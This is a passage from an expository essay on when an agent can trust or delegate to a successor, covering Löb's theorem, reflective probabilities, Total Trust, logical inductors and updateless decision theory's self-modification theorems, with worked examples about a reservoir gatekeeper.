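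Demski also came to think that it had been "wrong and silly" of him to insist on a definition of trust that forces the Löbian obstacle, though he hadn't re-read the whole exchange and still didn't claim to understand Rogers's approach. He noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are careful to say only that Löb's theorem naively *seems* to present an obstacle.

Demski is right about the 2013 paper, which goes on to propose several ways round the obstacle. But he seems to have conceded more than he needed to, since agents don't have to face the obstacle when trust is defined as willing reliance. An agent that uses Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism will hand over to its copy, and so will Payor's bot, so both trust themselves by the definition that Demski regretted. The naive logical agent doesn't trust itself, because of the rule for acting that its designers gave it. Demski could have stopped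 insisting that everyone use his definition and still used it himself to look for an agent that can decide to delegate.

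## What does trust require when beliefs come in degrees?

The naive logical agent stays at home because it acts only on proofs, but people don't. Someone who sets an alarm for six can roughly predict from past mornings whether she will get up when it rings, without proving anything about herself. So one could object that Löb's theorem is a problem only for a kind of reasoner nobody has encountered, and that an artificial agent could predict its own behavior in the same rough way people do.

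The objection is right that the obstacle depends on proof. But it gives no reason to be confident in rough predictions about oneself, and an agent that expects to rewrite itself many times needs a lot of confidence. If A is to rely on its later self because that self will probably reason well, we need to know what A must believe about the later self's probabilities, and whether those beliefs run into a version of Löb's theorem.

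### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem need not hold when probability replaces provability. Suppose a system has a symbol P for its own probabilities, and replace "φ is provable" in the theorem with "P(φ) is at least 0.9". The theorem would then be that if the system proves "if P(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ", it proves φ. A contradiction, ⊥, is a counterexample.

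1. The system proves that ⊥ is false.
2. It can also prove that it is almost certain of whatever it proves, so it proves that P(not ⊥) is above 0.99.
3. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it proves that P(⊥) is below 0.01.
4. "P(⊥) is at least 0.9" is therefore provably false, and a false statement implies anything. So the system proves "if P(⊥) is at least 0.9, then ⊥".

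If the theorem held, the system would have to prove ⊥, which it has just refuted. The argument fails at step 3 if we replace probabilities with proofs. A consistent system can refute ⊥, but by Gödel's second theorem it can't show that it has no proof of ⊥. It can show that it assigns ⊥ a low probability, because the probabilities of ⊥ and its negation must add up to 1.

Armstrong also found where the usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down. That proof requires that □φ implies □□φ. The exact counterpart would be that if P(φ) is at least 0.9, the system is almost certain that P(φ) is at least 0.9. In Armstrong's version, the system is almost certain that P(φ) is at least 0.8999, or any other number below 0.9, but perhaps not 0.9 itself. The proof works only if the system is almost certain of the exact bound.

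All this describes what a system with such probabilities would be like. It doesn't show that one exists.

### A probability function that describes itself

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduces a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that supplies a suitable function. Christiano and his co-authors show that a language, though it can't define truth for its own sentences, can contain a symbol for its own probabilities, provided that the function's knowledge of itself is very slightly blurred. Their condition is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

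if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

So if the function's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the function is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates why the blur is needed with a sentence, W: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(W) is 0.2, the function assigns probability 1 to P(W) being below 0.3, which is what W states, so P(W) ought to be 1. If P(W) is 0.5, the function assigns probability 0 to P(W) being below 0.3, so P(W) ought to be 0. The only value left is 0.3. The function then assigns probability 1 to P(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and to its lying in every narrower interval around 0.3, but none of these intervals settles whether P(W) is below 0.3. The function can therefore assign probability 0.3 to P(W) being below 0.3, which makes P(W) equal to 0.3 as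 required.

Yudkowsky cautioned that this didn't remove the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but not how to compute it, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later addressed Christiano's question of whether a formula in the language could define such a function. The function it describes is limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate it by making guesses that eventually settle, though the program can't determine when they have.

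The functions also assign some strange probabilities. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the function would give that statement probability 1. But that statement is G, so P(G) would be 1 after all. P(G) is therefore 1, which means the function gives probability 1 to P(G) being less than 1. It also gives probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.9, above 0.99, and above any other ordinary number less than 1. Under the function, the gap between P(G) and 1 is then greater than zero but smaller than one over any ordinary whole number. No ordinary number fits, so the function has to give probability 1 to there being "whole numbers" beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses G to prove that every such function gives probability zero to the ordinary whole numbers being the only ones. If A used one to judge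 whether the town stays dry on *every* day, the answer would also cover days numbered by these extra "whole numbers", which never come.

Another limit is closer to the one Gödel found. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a function satisfying the condition can't give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the condition. In Demski's terms, it alieves a rule that it can't believe. Campbell-Moore's alternative, *How to express self-referential probability*, drops the requirement that every sentence have a single probability, so a troublesome sentence like W may get only a range of probabilities.

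Christiano and his co-authors greatly loosened the logical limits on how a reasoner can describe itself, but a reasoner can know its own probabilities and still consider them unreliable.

### Adopting the expert's opinions

Philosophers have studied trust in terms of probabilities by asking how A's opinions should respond to what A learns about someone else's. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues compare several rules for doing this in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They use "expert" to mean any source of opinions that it would be wise to defer to, such as a well-informed person, one's current evidence or one's own better-informed later self.

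Under the best-known rule, *Reflection*, an agent who learns the expert's probabilities adopts exactly those probabilities. If A learns that B gives a storm a probability of 0.8, A gives it 0.8 too.

Reflection doesn't work for *modest* experts, which are less than certain that their own opinions are the expert's. Suppose that B is in fact the expert and has a set of probabilities that we can call ρ, but B is only 80 per cent sure that the expert's probabilities are ρ. (B may be unsure what its own probabilities are, or unsure that it is the expert.)

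1. For B to satisfy Reflection towards the expert, B's opinions on the supposition that the expert's probabilities are ρ must be ρ.
2. ρ gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the expert's probabilities are ρ.
3. But on the supposition that this claim is true, B has to give it a probability of 1, as anyone would.
4. So B can satisfy Reflection only if 0.8 equals 1.

The same happens with any number strictly between 0 and 1. An expert can avoid this problem if it gives its own actual opinions no chance of being the expert's, because it never has to suppose something it has ruled out. But this is hardly a promising form of self-trust. A has the same difficulty as B, because A can't satisfy Reflection if it leaves open that the expert is modest.

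If trust were defined by Reflection, a sensible doubt would be enough to prevent a sensible reasoner from trusting itself. This problem doesn't involve proofs, unlike the one the naive logical agent faces.

### Two worlds and an even bet

A simple case shows what is wrong with Reflection. Tonight will be either wet or dry, and A thinks these equally likely. A also knows that B gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever will actually happen.

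On a wet night, B gives a 0.2 probability to the night being dry, and on a dry night its probability for "wet" would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. B is therefore modest, in that it is only 80 per cent sure what its own probabilities are. That would be odd in a forecaster who has just announced them, but less odd in a large program that can't inspect all its own workings.

A can't satisfy Reflection here. If A learns that B assigns probability 0.8 to "wet", Reflection requires A to do the same. But B assigns 0.8 only on wet nights, so A should be certain that the night is wet.

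Now suppose A bets 1 on either wet or dry, at even odds. If A chooses the bet itself, it expects to win 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If A lets B's opinions decide, the bet is on wet when the night is wet and on dry when it is dry, so A wins 1 every time. A should therefore leave the bet to B, even though A wouldn't adopt B's opinions.

More surprisingly, B has a kind of self-trust without satisfying Reflection towards itself. Suppose the night is wet. B then expects a fixed bet on wet to win 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. But B can instead follow a policy of acting on its own opinions, whatever they turn out to be. This policy bets on wet if the night is wet and on dry if it is dry. B gives these cases probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy wins 1 in both, so B expects 1. B therefore expects to do better by relying on its own opinions than by fixing a bet in advance.

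Philosophers have tried to repair Reflection by having A adopt the opinions the expert *would* have after learning what its own opinions were. This is *New Reflection*, and it works in the example, since B would also become certain that the night was wet. Unfortunately, it works equally well if we turn B into an *anti-expert* that gives 0.8 to whichever kind of night it is not. On learning the anti-expert's number, A can again work out what sort of night it is, and so could the anti-expert. New Reflection therefore counts A as deferring to a source that A knows to favour the wrong answer every time. The bets distinguish the two sources at once:

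| Source of opinions | A chooses a bet | A lets the source decide | The source fixes its own bet | The source acts on its opinions, whatever they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Anti-expert | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | −1 |

The anti-expert doesn't trust itself either, because it would rather fix a bet in advance than act on its own opinions. We would hope for this preference in a reasoner that knows it is perverse.

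### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that A defers to an expert when A would rather let the expert's opinions decide than choose for itself, whatever the decision. They call this condition *Value* and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. More precisely, A considers a list of options, each with a payoff in every possible world, and the expert recommends the option with the highest average payoff, weighted by the expert's probabilities. Value holds if, for every such list, A expects at least as high a payoff from following the recommendation as from choosing any single option on the list.

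This is willing reliance in mathematical form, but one can't go through every possible decision to check it. Dorst and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent condition on A's opinions, which they call *Total Trust*. For every quantity X and every number t,

A's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

An estimate of X is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Total Trust uses "at least" where Reflection uses "exactly", which leaves room for modesty. In the example, when A learns that B gives "wet" at least 0.8, A's probability for "wet" becomes 1, which is at least 0.8.

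We can check the whole condition for that example. Let X be x on a wet night and y on a dry one, with x the larger. B's estimate is 0.8x + 0.2y on a wet night and 0.2x + 0.8y on a dry one. If only the wet-night estimate reaches t, A learns that the night is wet and estimates X at x, which is at least 0.8x + 0.2y and so at least t. If both estimates reach t, A learns nothing and still estimates X at halfway between x and y. This is no lower than 0.2x + 0.8y, which is at least t. (If y is the larger, swap the nights.)

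The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. To see why Value requires Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails because B sometimes values a gamble at 10 or more, and A thinks the gamble is worth only 7 on average in those cases. Suppose also that the choice is between the gamble and a sure 9, and that B never values the gamble at between 9 and 10. B then takes the gamble exactly when B values it at 10 or more. A expects only 7 in those cases, so A would do better by always taking the 9, and Value fails.

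In the other direction, suppose Total Trust holds and there are two options, X and Y. Leaving ties aside, B chooses X exactly when B's estimate of the difference X − Y is above zero. By Total Trust, A's estimate of the difference in those cases is at least zero. So when B chooses X, A expects X to be at least as good as Y, and the same reasoning applies when B chooses Y. Longer lists of options need a much harder argument, because B's choice between two options also depends on the rest of the list.

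Dorst had earlier conjectured that trusting the expert about claims would be enough, without any mention of quantities. This trust would require that if the expert gives a claim a probability of at least t, A does too, and that the same holds for probabilities conditional on some further claim. The joint paper refutes the conjecture with an example that has three possible worlds. A can decline a contract and get nothing, or take it, in which case it pays 29 in world 1, loses 3 in world 2 and loses 13 in world 3.

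| Whose opinions | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimated value of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert's, in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| The expert's, in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The expert's, in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

A satisfies the rule for every claim, including the conditional version. Yet the expert would take the contract in any of the three worlds, and A expects to lose by it. A does violate Total Trust, because A is already certain that the expert's estimate is at least 0.3, so learning this leaves A's own estimate at −0.26.

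The theorem shows that an agent A with probabilities is willing to leave every decision to B's judgment exactly when A's beliefs about B meet a certain condition. This connects willing reliance with belief in the other's reasoning, a link that was missing from the dispute between Demski and Rogers. The condition doesn't require A to have proof that B is right, or to adopt B's opinions on learning them. Being willing to leave B *one* critical task requires less than this condition, since A then needs to compare only the options in that task.

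### When is an expert's self-trust justified?

Dorst and colleagues also describe which experts deserve Total Trust. Each set of opinions that the expert might turn out to have must be a weighted average of what it would become on learning that it was the expert's and the other candidate sets that it leaves open. A's opinions must also be an average of the candidates. On a wet night in the two-world example, B would give "wet" a probability of 1 if it learned what its opinions were, and the other candidate gives it 0.2. B's actual 0.8 is three quarters of 1 plus one quarter of 0.2. The anti-expert's 0.2 is lower than both 1 and 0.8, so it can't be an average of them.

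If every candidate passes this test, each totally trusts the expert and therefore trusts itself. The test is more informative than simply requiring trust to be reflexive, because it shows which self-doubts are compatible with self-trust.

An agent who doesn't trust their later opinions can be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, A is now undecided between wet and dry but becomes the anti-expert overnight. In the evening, a bookmaker offers A a bet that pays 1.9 if the night is wet and loses 0.1 if it is dry. A expects to gain 0.9 and accepts. Later the bookmaker offers another bet, which pays 2 if the night is dry and loses 2 if it is wet. If the night is wet, A now thinks it is probably dry, so A accepts and loses 2, for a total loss of 0.1. If the night is dry, A thinks it is probably wet and declines the second bet, but has still lost 0.1 on the first.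 Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss of this kind exactly when A's earlier opinions fail to value the later ones.

That doesn't mean A should trust its later self in order to avoid the loss, any more than Ulysses should have trusted his. The loss shows that something is wrong with the change of opinion, and A can best protect itself by keeping its later self from betting.

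### What Total Trust leaves out

In Dorst and colleagues' set-up, choices are made using the probabilities of the expert, B, and A's payoffs. The set-up leaves out B's own wishes, so willing reliance on B requires both Total Trust, or enough of it for the task, and some reason to expect that B will use its opinions for A's purposes. Total Trust in an exact copy of A is therefore closer to willing reliance than Total Trust in a stranger, because the copy is more likely to share A's purposes.

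Total Trust also covers every question, whereas most trust between people is local. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom we believe about tomorrow's weather but wouldn't ask whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. We can restrict Value to decisions whose payoffs depend only on the weather, and Total Trust to quantities that do too. They prove that the restricted Value implies the restricted Total Trust, but only conjecture the converse, so half of the equivalence was still open when they wrote for a trustor who relies on B only about floods.

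Local trust can also hold without Reflection when the expert has no doubts about itself. In a case adapted from their paper, there are four equally likely situations, with rain in two of them. B gives rain a probability of 1 in one rainy situation, 0 in one dry situation, and 0.6 in the other two. Rain and dry weather are equally likely when B gives 0.6, so B is overconfident and A should give rain a probability of 0.5, which violates Reflection.

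Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains and loses 1.2 if it doesn't. B takes the bet when B's confidence in rain is 1 or 0.6, and declines it when that confidence is 0. Over the four situations the results are 1, 1, −1.2 and 0, an average of 0.2. If A always takes the bet, the average is −0.1, and if A always declines, it is 0. So A should let B decide, despite B's overconfidence. *Local Trust* makes the same point about an adviser called Alice who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure, and stresses that one has to choose whether to delegate before finding out what she thinks.

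The timing matters because A could do better still by hearing B's opinion before deciding. If A hears "0.6", A declines the bet, and the average rises to 0.25. Value compares letting B decide with choosing in ignorance of B's opinions, not with asking B and then deciding for oneself. At the dam, an A who totally trusts B may therefore still have good reason to telephone every evening, if calls are cheap. Total Trust is the appropriate condition when A has to leave before B has reached an opinion, which is also when the Löbian obstacle arises.

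### Logical inductors and their later selves

The experts in these examples have no trouble with mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to give every theorem a probability of 1, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Such a reasoner doesn't need a faster successor's proofs. To apply Total Trust to A's original predicament, we need an account of how to be uncertain about what one hasn't yet worked out.

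*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents such an account, first published at greater length in 2016. It models the reasoner as a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, which is its probability for that sentence, and will buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover settles more and more sentences. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

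One consequence is a theorem about self-trust. Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, and let m be some later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above p) is at least p

The inductor already gives φ a probability of about p or more, given that it will later give φ a probability above p. Roughly, this is because a trader could otherwise exploit it. Suppose that on day 10 a trader buys a share in φ from the inductor for 0.5, and the sale is void unless the inductor's price for φ on day 100 is above 0.8. If the sale stands, the trader sells the share back on day 100 for more than 0.8, and makes at least 0.3 without knowing anything about φ. If the inductor kept making mistakes like this, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

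The rough formula isn't quite true, because sentences like W cause trouble again. Let V be the sentence "the inductor's probability for V on day 100 will be at most 0.3". If that probability turns out to be above 0.3, V is false, so the inductor ought to give V a probability of 0 on that supposition, not 0.3. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that is 0 when the later probability is at most p, rises steadily as the probability goes above p, and reaches 1 at p + δ, for some small δ. Counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the exact statement is that

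the inductor's estimate of φ × w is at least p × its estimate of w

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n increases. Cases in which the later probability is only just above p now count for very little, and V does no harm.

This is the single-claim rule with a softened threshold, and the single-claim rule is weaker than Total Trust. A companion theorem in the 2016 paper gives a similar result for estimates of quantities with a limited range, so logical inductors come close to Total Trust in their later selves. They do this without proving that their methods are sound or knowing in advance what their later selves will conclude.

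The theorem has serious limits as an account of delegation. It guarantees only that the error disappears in the long run and gives no date by which it must be small, so an inductor could satisfy the theorem and still have very inaccurate beliefs about its later self on day 1,000. The trust also extends only to later stages of the same inductor, not to a rival inductor or a rewritten version. And the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give for building an inductor is far too slow to use.

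A logical inductor also does nothing except set prices. Theorists have since used inductors as parts of agents that are meant to tile, but the self-trust theorem concerns a reasoner with no actions to choose and no goals. To rely on its later self at the dam, A would also need to expect that the later self will still want the town dry, and that A's decision to leave won't impair the later self's judgment.

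## Can trust be defined as not wanting to change the other agent?

A logical inductor only sets prices, but A has to decide what to do about B, the agent that will run the gates, and could change it. Demski and colleagues say that a trustor trusts a trustee when it does not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity. If A could rewrite B's program before leaving but would rather keep B as it is, A trusts B.

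Whether this definition works depends on which modifications A can choose from. If A can change only B's working hours and is happy with them, we learn very little about what A thinks of B's judgment. If A could replace B with any program, A would trust B only if A thought no program would do better, and almost no agent would meet that standard. So the definition has to specify which modifications are available.

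Demski and colleagues apply the definition to *agent-moments*, each of which is an agent at the point of making a single decision. An agent in the everyday sense is a collection of these moments. A set of properties tiles when earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile by itself. Suppose A never drains the reservoir and doesn't want its later selves to drain it either. A will keep this property only if its later selves still care about the farms and reason well about protecting them, so those properties have to last too.

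### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* (2009) shows how an agent can want to change a successor that shares its goals and makes no factual mistakes. Omega, a being that predicts A perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks A for $10. On tails, Omega gives A $100 if A would have paid on heads. A knows all of this.

Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now let B be A's successor, who will see the coin. If B updates on what it sees in the usual way, then on heads it concludes that the $100 is out of reach and paying can only lose $10, so it refuses. Omega foresees this, so B gets nothing on tails either. A would therefore accept any modification costing less than $45 that made B pay, which means that A doesn't trust B under the definition.

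B is right that the coin landed heads, and A would agree with B if A saw the coin. A may even have Total Trust in B's opinions. The theorem that Total Trust makes A willing to leave every decision to B assumes that each option pays a fixed amount in each possible world. It doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because the payment on tails depends on what B would have done on heads.

A wants to change B whether or not B acts wrongly, so we can apply the definition without settling which act is right. One could argue that B does nothing wrong because paying is the best *policy* while refusing is the best *action*, so A and B are answering different questions. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in William MacAskill. He rejects it, partly because he thinks that an agent is a collection of decisions with some continuity of purpose,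 which A and B lack if A would pay to overrule B.

Demski also considers a stricter version of such problems, in which Omega is not allowed to fool the agents it imagines. When B sees heads, it would then have to accept that it might exist only in Omega's calculation. The real B sees heads in half of all cases and the imagined B sees heads in the other half, so B should think it equally likely that it is real or imagined. If B cares about the money that the real B would receive, paying is again worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. B therefore pays even though it updates, and A has no reason to change it.

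### Decision theories that recommend their own replacement

Demski and colleagues suggest treating tiling as a condition of rationality, on the grounds that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. *Seeking Collaborators* claims that this requirement rules out most existing decision theories.

*Causal decision theory*, which recommends the action that would cause the best results, fails the test in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take just the closed box. By the time the agent chooses, the contents are fixed, so a causal agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Before the prediction, the same agent would want to change itself into one that takes only the closed box.

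But an agent can also be content with its later self when it shouldn't be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who has obtained an agent's original source code and inspects it to predict how the agent would respond to a demand for money. The agent can then rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides whether to release a virus, and it would do better to become an agent that refuses to pay. A causal agent sees no point in rewriting itself, because the blackmailer already has the code and nothing the agent does now can change how that copy behaves. So it stays as it is, and its later self would pay. By the definition, this agent trusts its later self, at least with respect to that rewrite. Tiling is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good decision theory.

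### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. Informally, an agent that follows it asks which action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, had it considered that it might end up in its present situation. It evaluates actions using its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately:

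in situation o, take the action a with the highest expected utility, given that the agent responds to o with a

In counterfactual mugging, paying on heads has an expected utility of 45 under the prior, so a UDT 1.0 agent pays. Its predecessor has no reason to change it.

Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it gives to pressing green in the other round, and suppose that its choice in this round doesn't affect q. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses green only if q is above 1/3. If q is 0.2 in both rounds, green looks to be worth $2 and red $4, and the agent presses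 red twice. (If it couldn't tell the rounds apart, it would press green, because a single choice would settle both.)

UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, chooses a whole *policy* at once, which is a list of what to do in every situation:

adopt the policy with the highest expected utility, given that it is the agent's policy

Pressing green in both rounds is worth $10, so UDT 1.1 adopts that policy. A UDT 1.0 agent that pressed red would want to force its other choice to be green, so it doesn't trust itself in this problem.

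An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. Suppose Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets A watch some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega bases the reward on what A would have done on heads after the practice tosses it actually saw. If A estimates from them that the probability of heads is p, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 10/11. At p = 0.95 it is −4.5, so A refuses. In another version, Omega bases the reward on how likely A was to pay across every series of practice tosses it might have seen. Refusing after one series then lowers the reward after all the others, so A pays no matter which series it sees. A would therefore want its successor to learn from the practice tosses in the first version but not in the second.

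### Three theorems about self-modification

UDT seems not to need to restrict its own future choices, but according to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a theorem showing this. They offer three, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

Some of an agent's actions are *self-modifying*, which here means that they force the agent to take particular actions in other situations. Each has an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. Suppose A would normally keep gate 3 shut on a wet Tuesday, but its policy is to rewrite itself on Monday so that it will open the gate if Tuesday is wet. We can replace this with a policy of pretending to rewrite itself on Monday and opening the gate on a wet Tuesday. Replacing every self-modification in this way gives the *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour. The paper assumes that this procedure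 always ends and gives a single result.

The first theorem also needs *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A may lose utility for walking east, since it could walk in another direction, but not for running on the wrong kind of processor. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because any agent would have a reason to rewrite itself in a world that rewarded doing so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a comparable assumption, that an agent's beliefs and possible utility functions don't depend on its modifications.

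*Theorem 1. Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.* The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π that includes self-modification, and let e be its effective policy.
2. e contains no self-modification, so e is its own effective policy. π and e therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. UDT 1.1 can choose e directly, so π can't be better than every policy without self-modification.

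The word "strictly" leaves open that an agent might rewrite itself when it is indifferent to the change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses this in a related model by letting the agent modify itself only if doing so strictly increases value, since otherwise the effort would gain nothing. It then proves that the agent never modifies itself.

Theorem 1 shows little about trust, because UDT 1.1 settles Monday's and Tuesday's actions in one calculation. Monday's agent therefore relies on Tuesday's much as A could rely on a fixed timetable. By the Vingean principle, A should be able to approve B without working out everything B will do. UDT 1.0 is more promising here because it chooses each action while still uncertain about the others.

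*Theorem 2. If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.* *Policy Coordination* means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, is at least as good as what the agent actually does. This fails for the two buttons, where pressing green twice is the better policy but green looks worse in each round. When both conditions hold, the agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy, so the effective policy's action in the present situation, which isn't self-modifying, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes.

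Demski and colleagues call the assumption behind this result "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent trusts itself only by assuming its decisions are good.

### Where the agent reasons about its successor

The third theorem is also about UDT 1.0, but it derives trust from what the agent knows about its own decision rule. It concerns pairs of situations, which we can call today and tomorrow, and it has five assumptions. The first two are about modifications:

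- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewriting oneself today to take action c tomorrow is worth the same as imitating the rewrite today and taking c tomorrow anyway.

The other three are about what the agent believes:

- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: it is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule tomorrow, though it needn't know which action the rule will select.
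- *Action Coordination*: it is certain that the action the rule selects for tomorrow is also tomorrow's half of the best combination of actions for the two days, with no self-modification today.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: suppose it knows only that tomorrow's action will be tomorrow's half of the best combination, whatever that is. It still expects, if it chooses well today, to do at least as well as it would with the best combination spelled out.

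*Theorem 3. Given these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.* Suppose A is thinking of rewriting itself today so that it will take action c tomorrow.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as imitating the rewrite today and taking c tomorrow.
2. That is one combination of actions among many, so it is worth no more than the best combination.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, A expects at least as much if it chooses well today and leaves tomorrow to the unnamed half of the best combination.
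4. By Action Coordination, that half is simply what A's rule will select tomorrow.
5. A knows that it will follow the rule tomorrow, so this adds nothing to what A already believes. The best action today that isn't self-modifying is therefore worth at least as much as the rewrite.

A doesn't know what its later self will do, but leaves it alone because A believes that it will follow a certain rule and that following this rule will lead to good choices. The definition mentions only A's preferences about modifications, but the theorem explains those preferences by A's belief in the other's reasoning. Unlike the naive logical agent, A doesn't have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true.

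### How good is a choice one hasn't yet made?

Demski and colleagues call their model's restrictions on self-modification severe. A modification always works, and it can't depend on the agent's current policy. They hope to relax the limit of one change at a time, but expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

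They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the best schedule for the gates is worth 70 and most of the others are worth about 40. A hasn't compared them all and isn't sure that its later self will find the best one, so it estimates the later self's choice at 55. If A happens to have noticed the schedule worth 70, it will want to force that schedule on its later self. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this by requiring A to value the unseen choice at 70 or more. But an estimate of 55 seems reasonable when there are 10²⁷ possible schedules for a month.

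In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a mathematics PhD student named Ed tries to weaken this assumption. The manuscript is on a personal website, apparently without peer review. Its first result is easy to check because the proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once. If A undervalues its later choice by at most 15, it will prefer a rewrite by at most 15. Ed then argues that under further conditions this shortfall averages out to zero as the agent learns. In the version with the fewest assumptions about the environment, the agent must try every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. At the dam, such an agent would keep trying combinations that flood the town.

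Another problem is where an updateless agent's prior comes from. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics, such as a logical inductor, starts with beliefs that can be almost anything. Such an agent would be foolish to act on the commitments it would have made from those initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that suitable extra conditions would let an updateless agent use what it has since worked out, but they don't have a theorem. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts the need for a prior as a real disadvantage of UDT. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because its advice depends only on the agent's present beliefs and options. One question he considers open is which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

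### A gatekeeper nobody can improve

Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the town dry for a month, and the only changes A can make to B would reduce that chance. If a dry month is a gain of 1 and a flood is a loss of 20, leaving B in charge is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4, while staying at home is worth 0. A has no wish to modify B, so A trusts B by the definition, even though A would not employ B. Similarly, a chess player has no wish to change an opponent who blunders in every game, but it would be strange to call that trust.

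The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. If B's chance of success is 97 per cent, leaving B in charge is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37, so A willingly goes on holiday. If a free training course would raise the chance to 99 per cent, the holiday would be worth 0.79, and A would rather send B on the course first. If trust means not wanting to change the other agent, A doesn't trust B, even though A would leave B in charge of the dam without the course. If the course costs 0.5, A no longer wants to send B, and so trusts B because the course has become more expensive. Stipulating that modifications are free avoids this result. The theorems in effect do so, because a self-modification and its imitation are worth the same apart from the action that the modification forces.

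A decides whether to rely on B by comparing leaving B in charge with doing without B. A decides whether to modify B by comparing B with altered versions of it. These comparisons are separate when B is a stranger, because A can decline to rely on B and leave it unchanged. But A can't decline to have a later self. Ulysses could avoid relying on his later self, who would hear the Sirens, only by having himself tied to the mast, which changed what that later self could do. Declining to rely on one's later self is therefore nearly the same as wanting to change it. Defining trust as not wanting to change the other agent works well for tiling, its original purpose, but less well as a general account of when to delegate.

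### Applications and the state of the research

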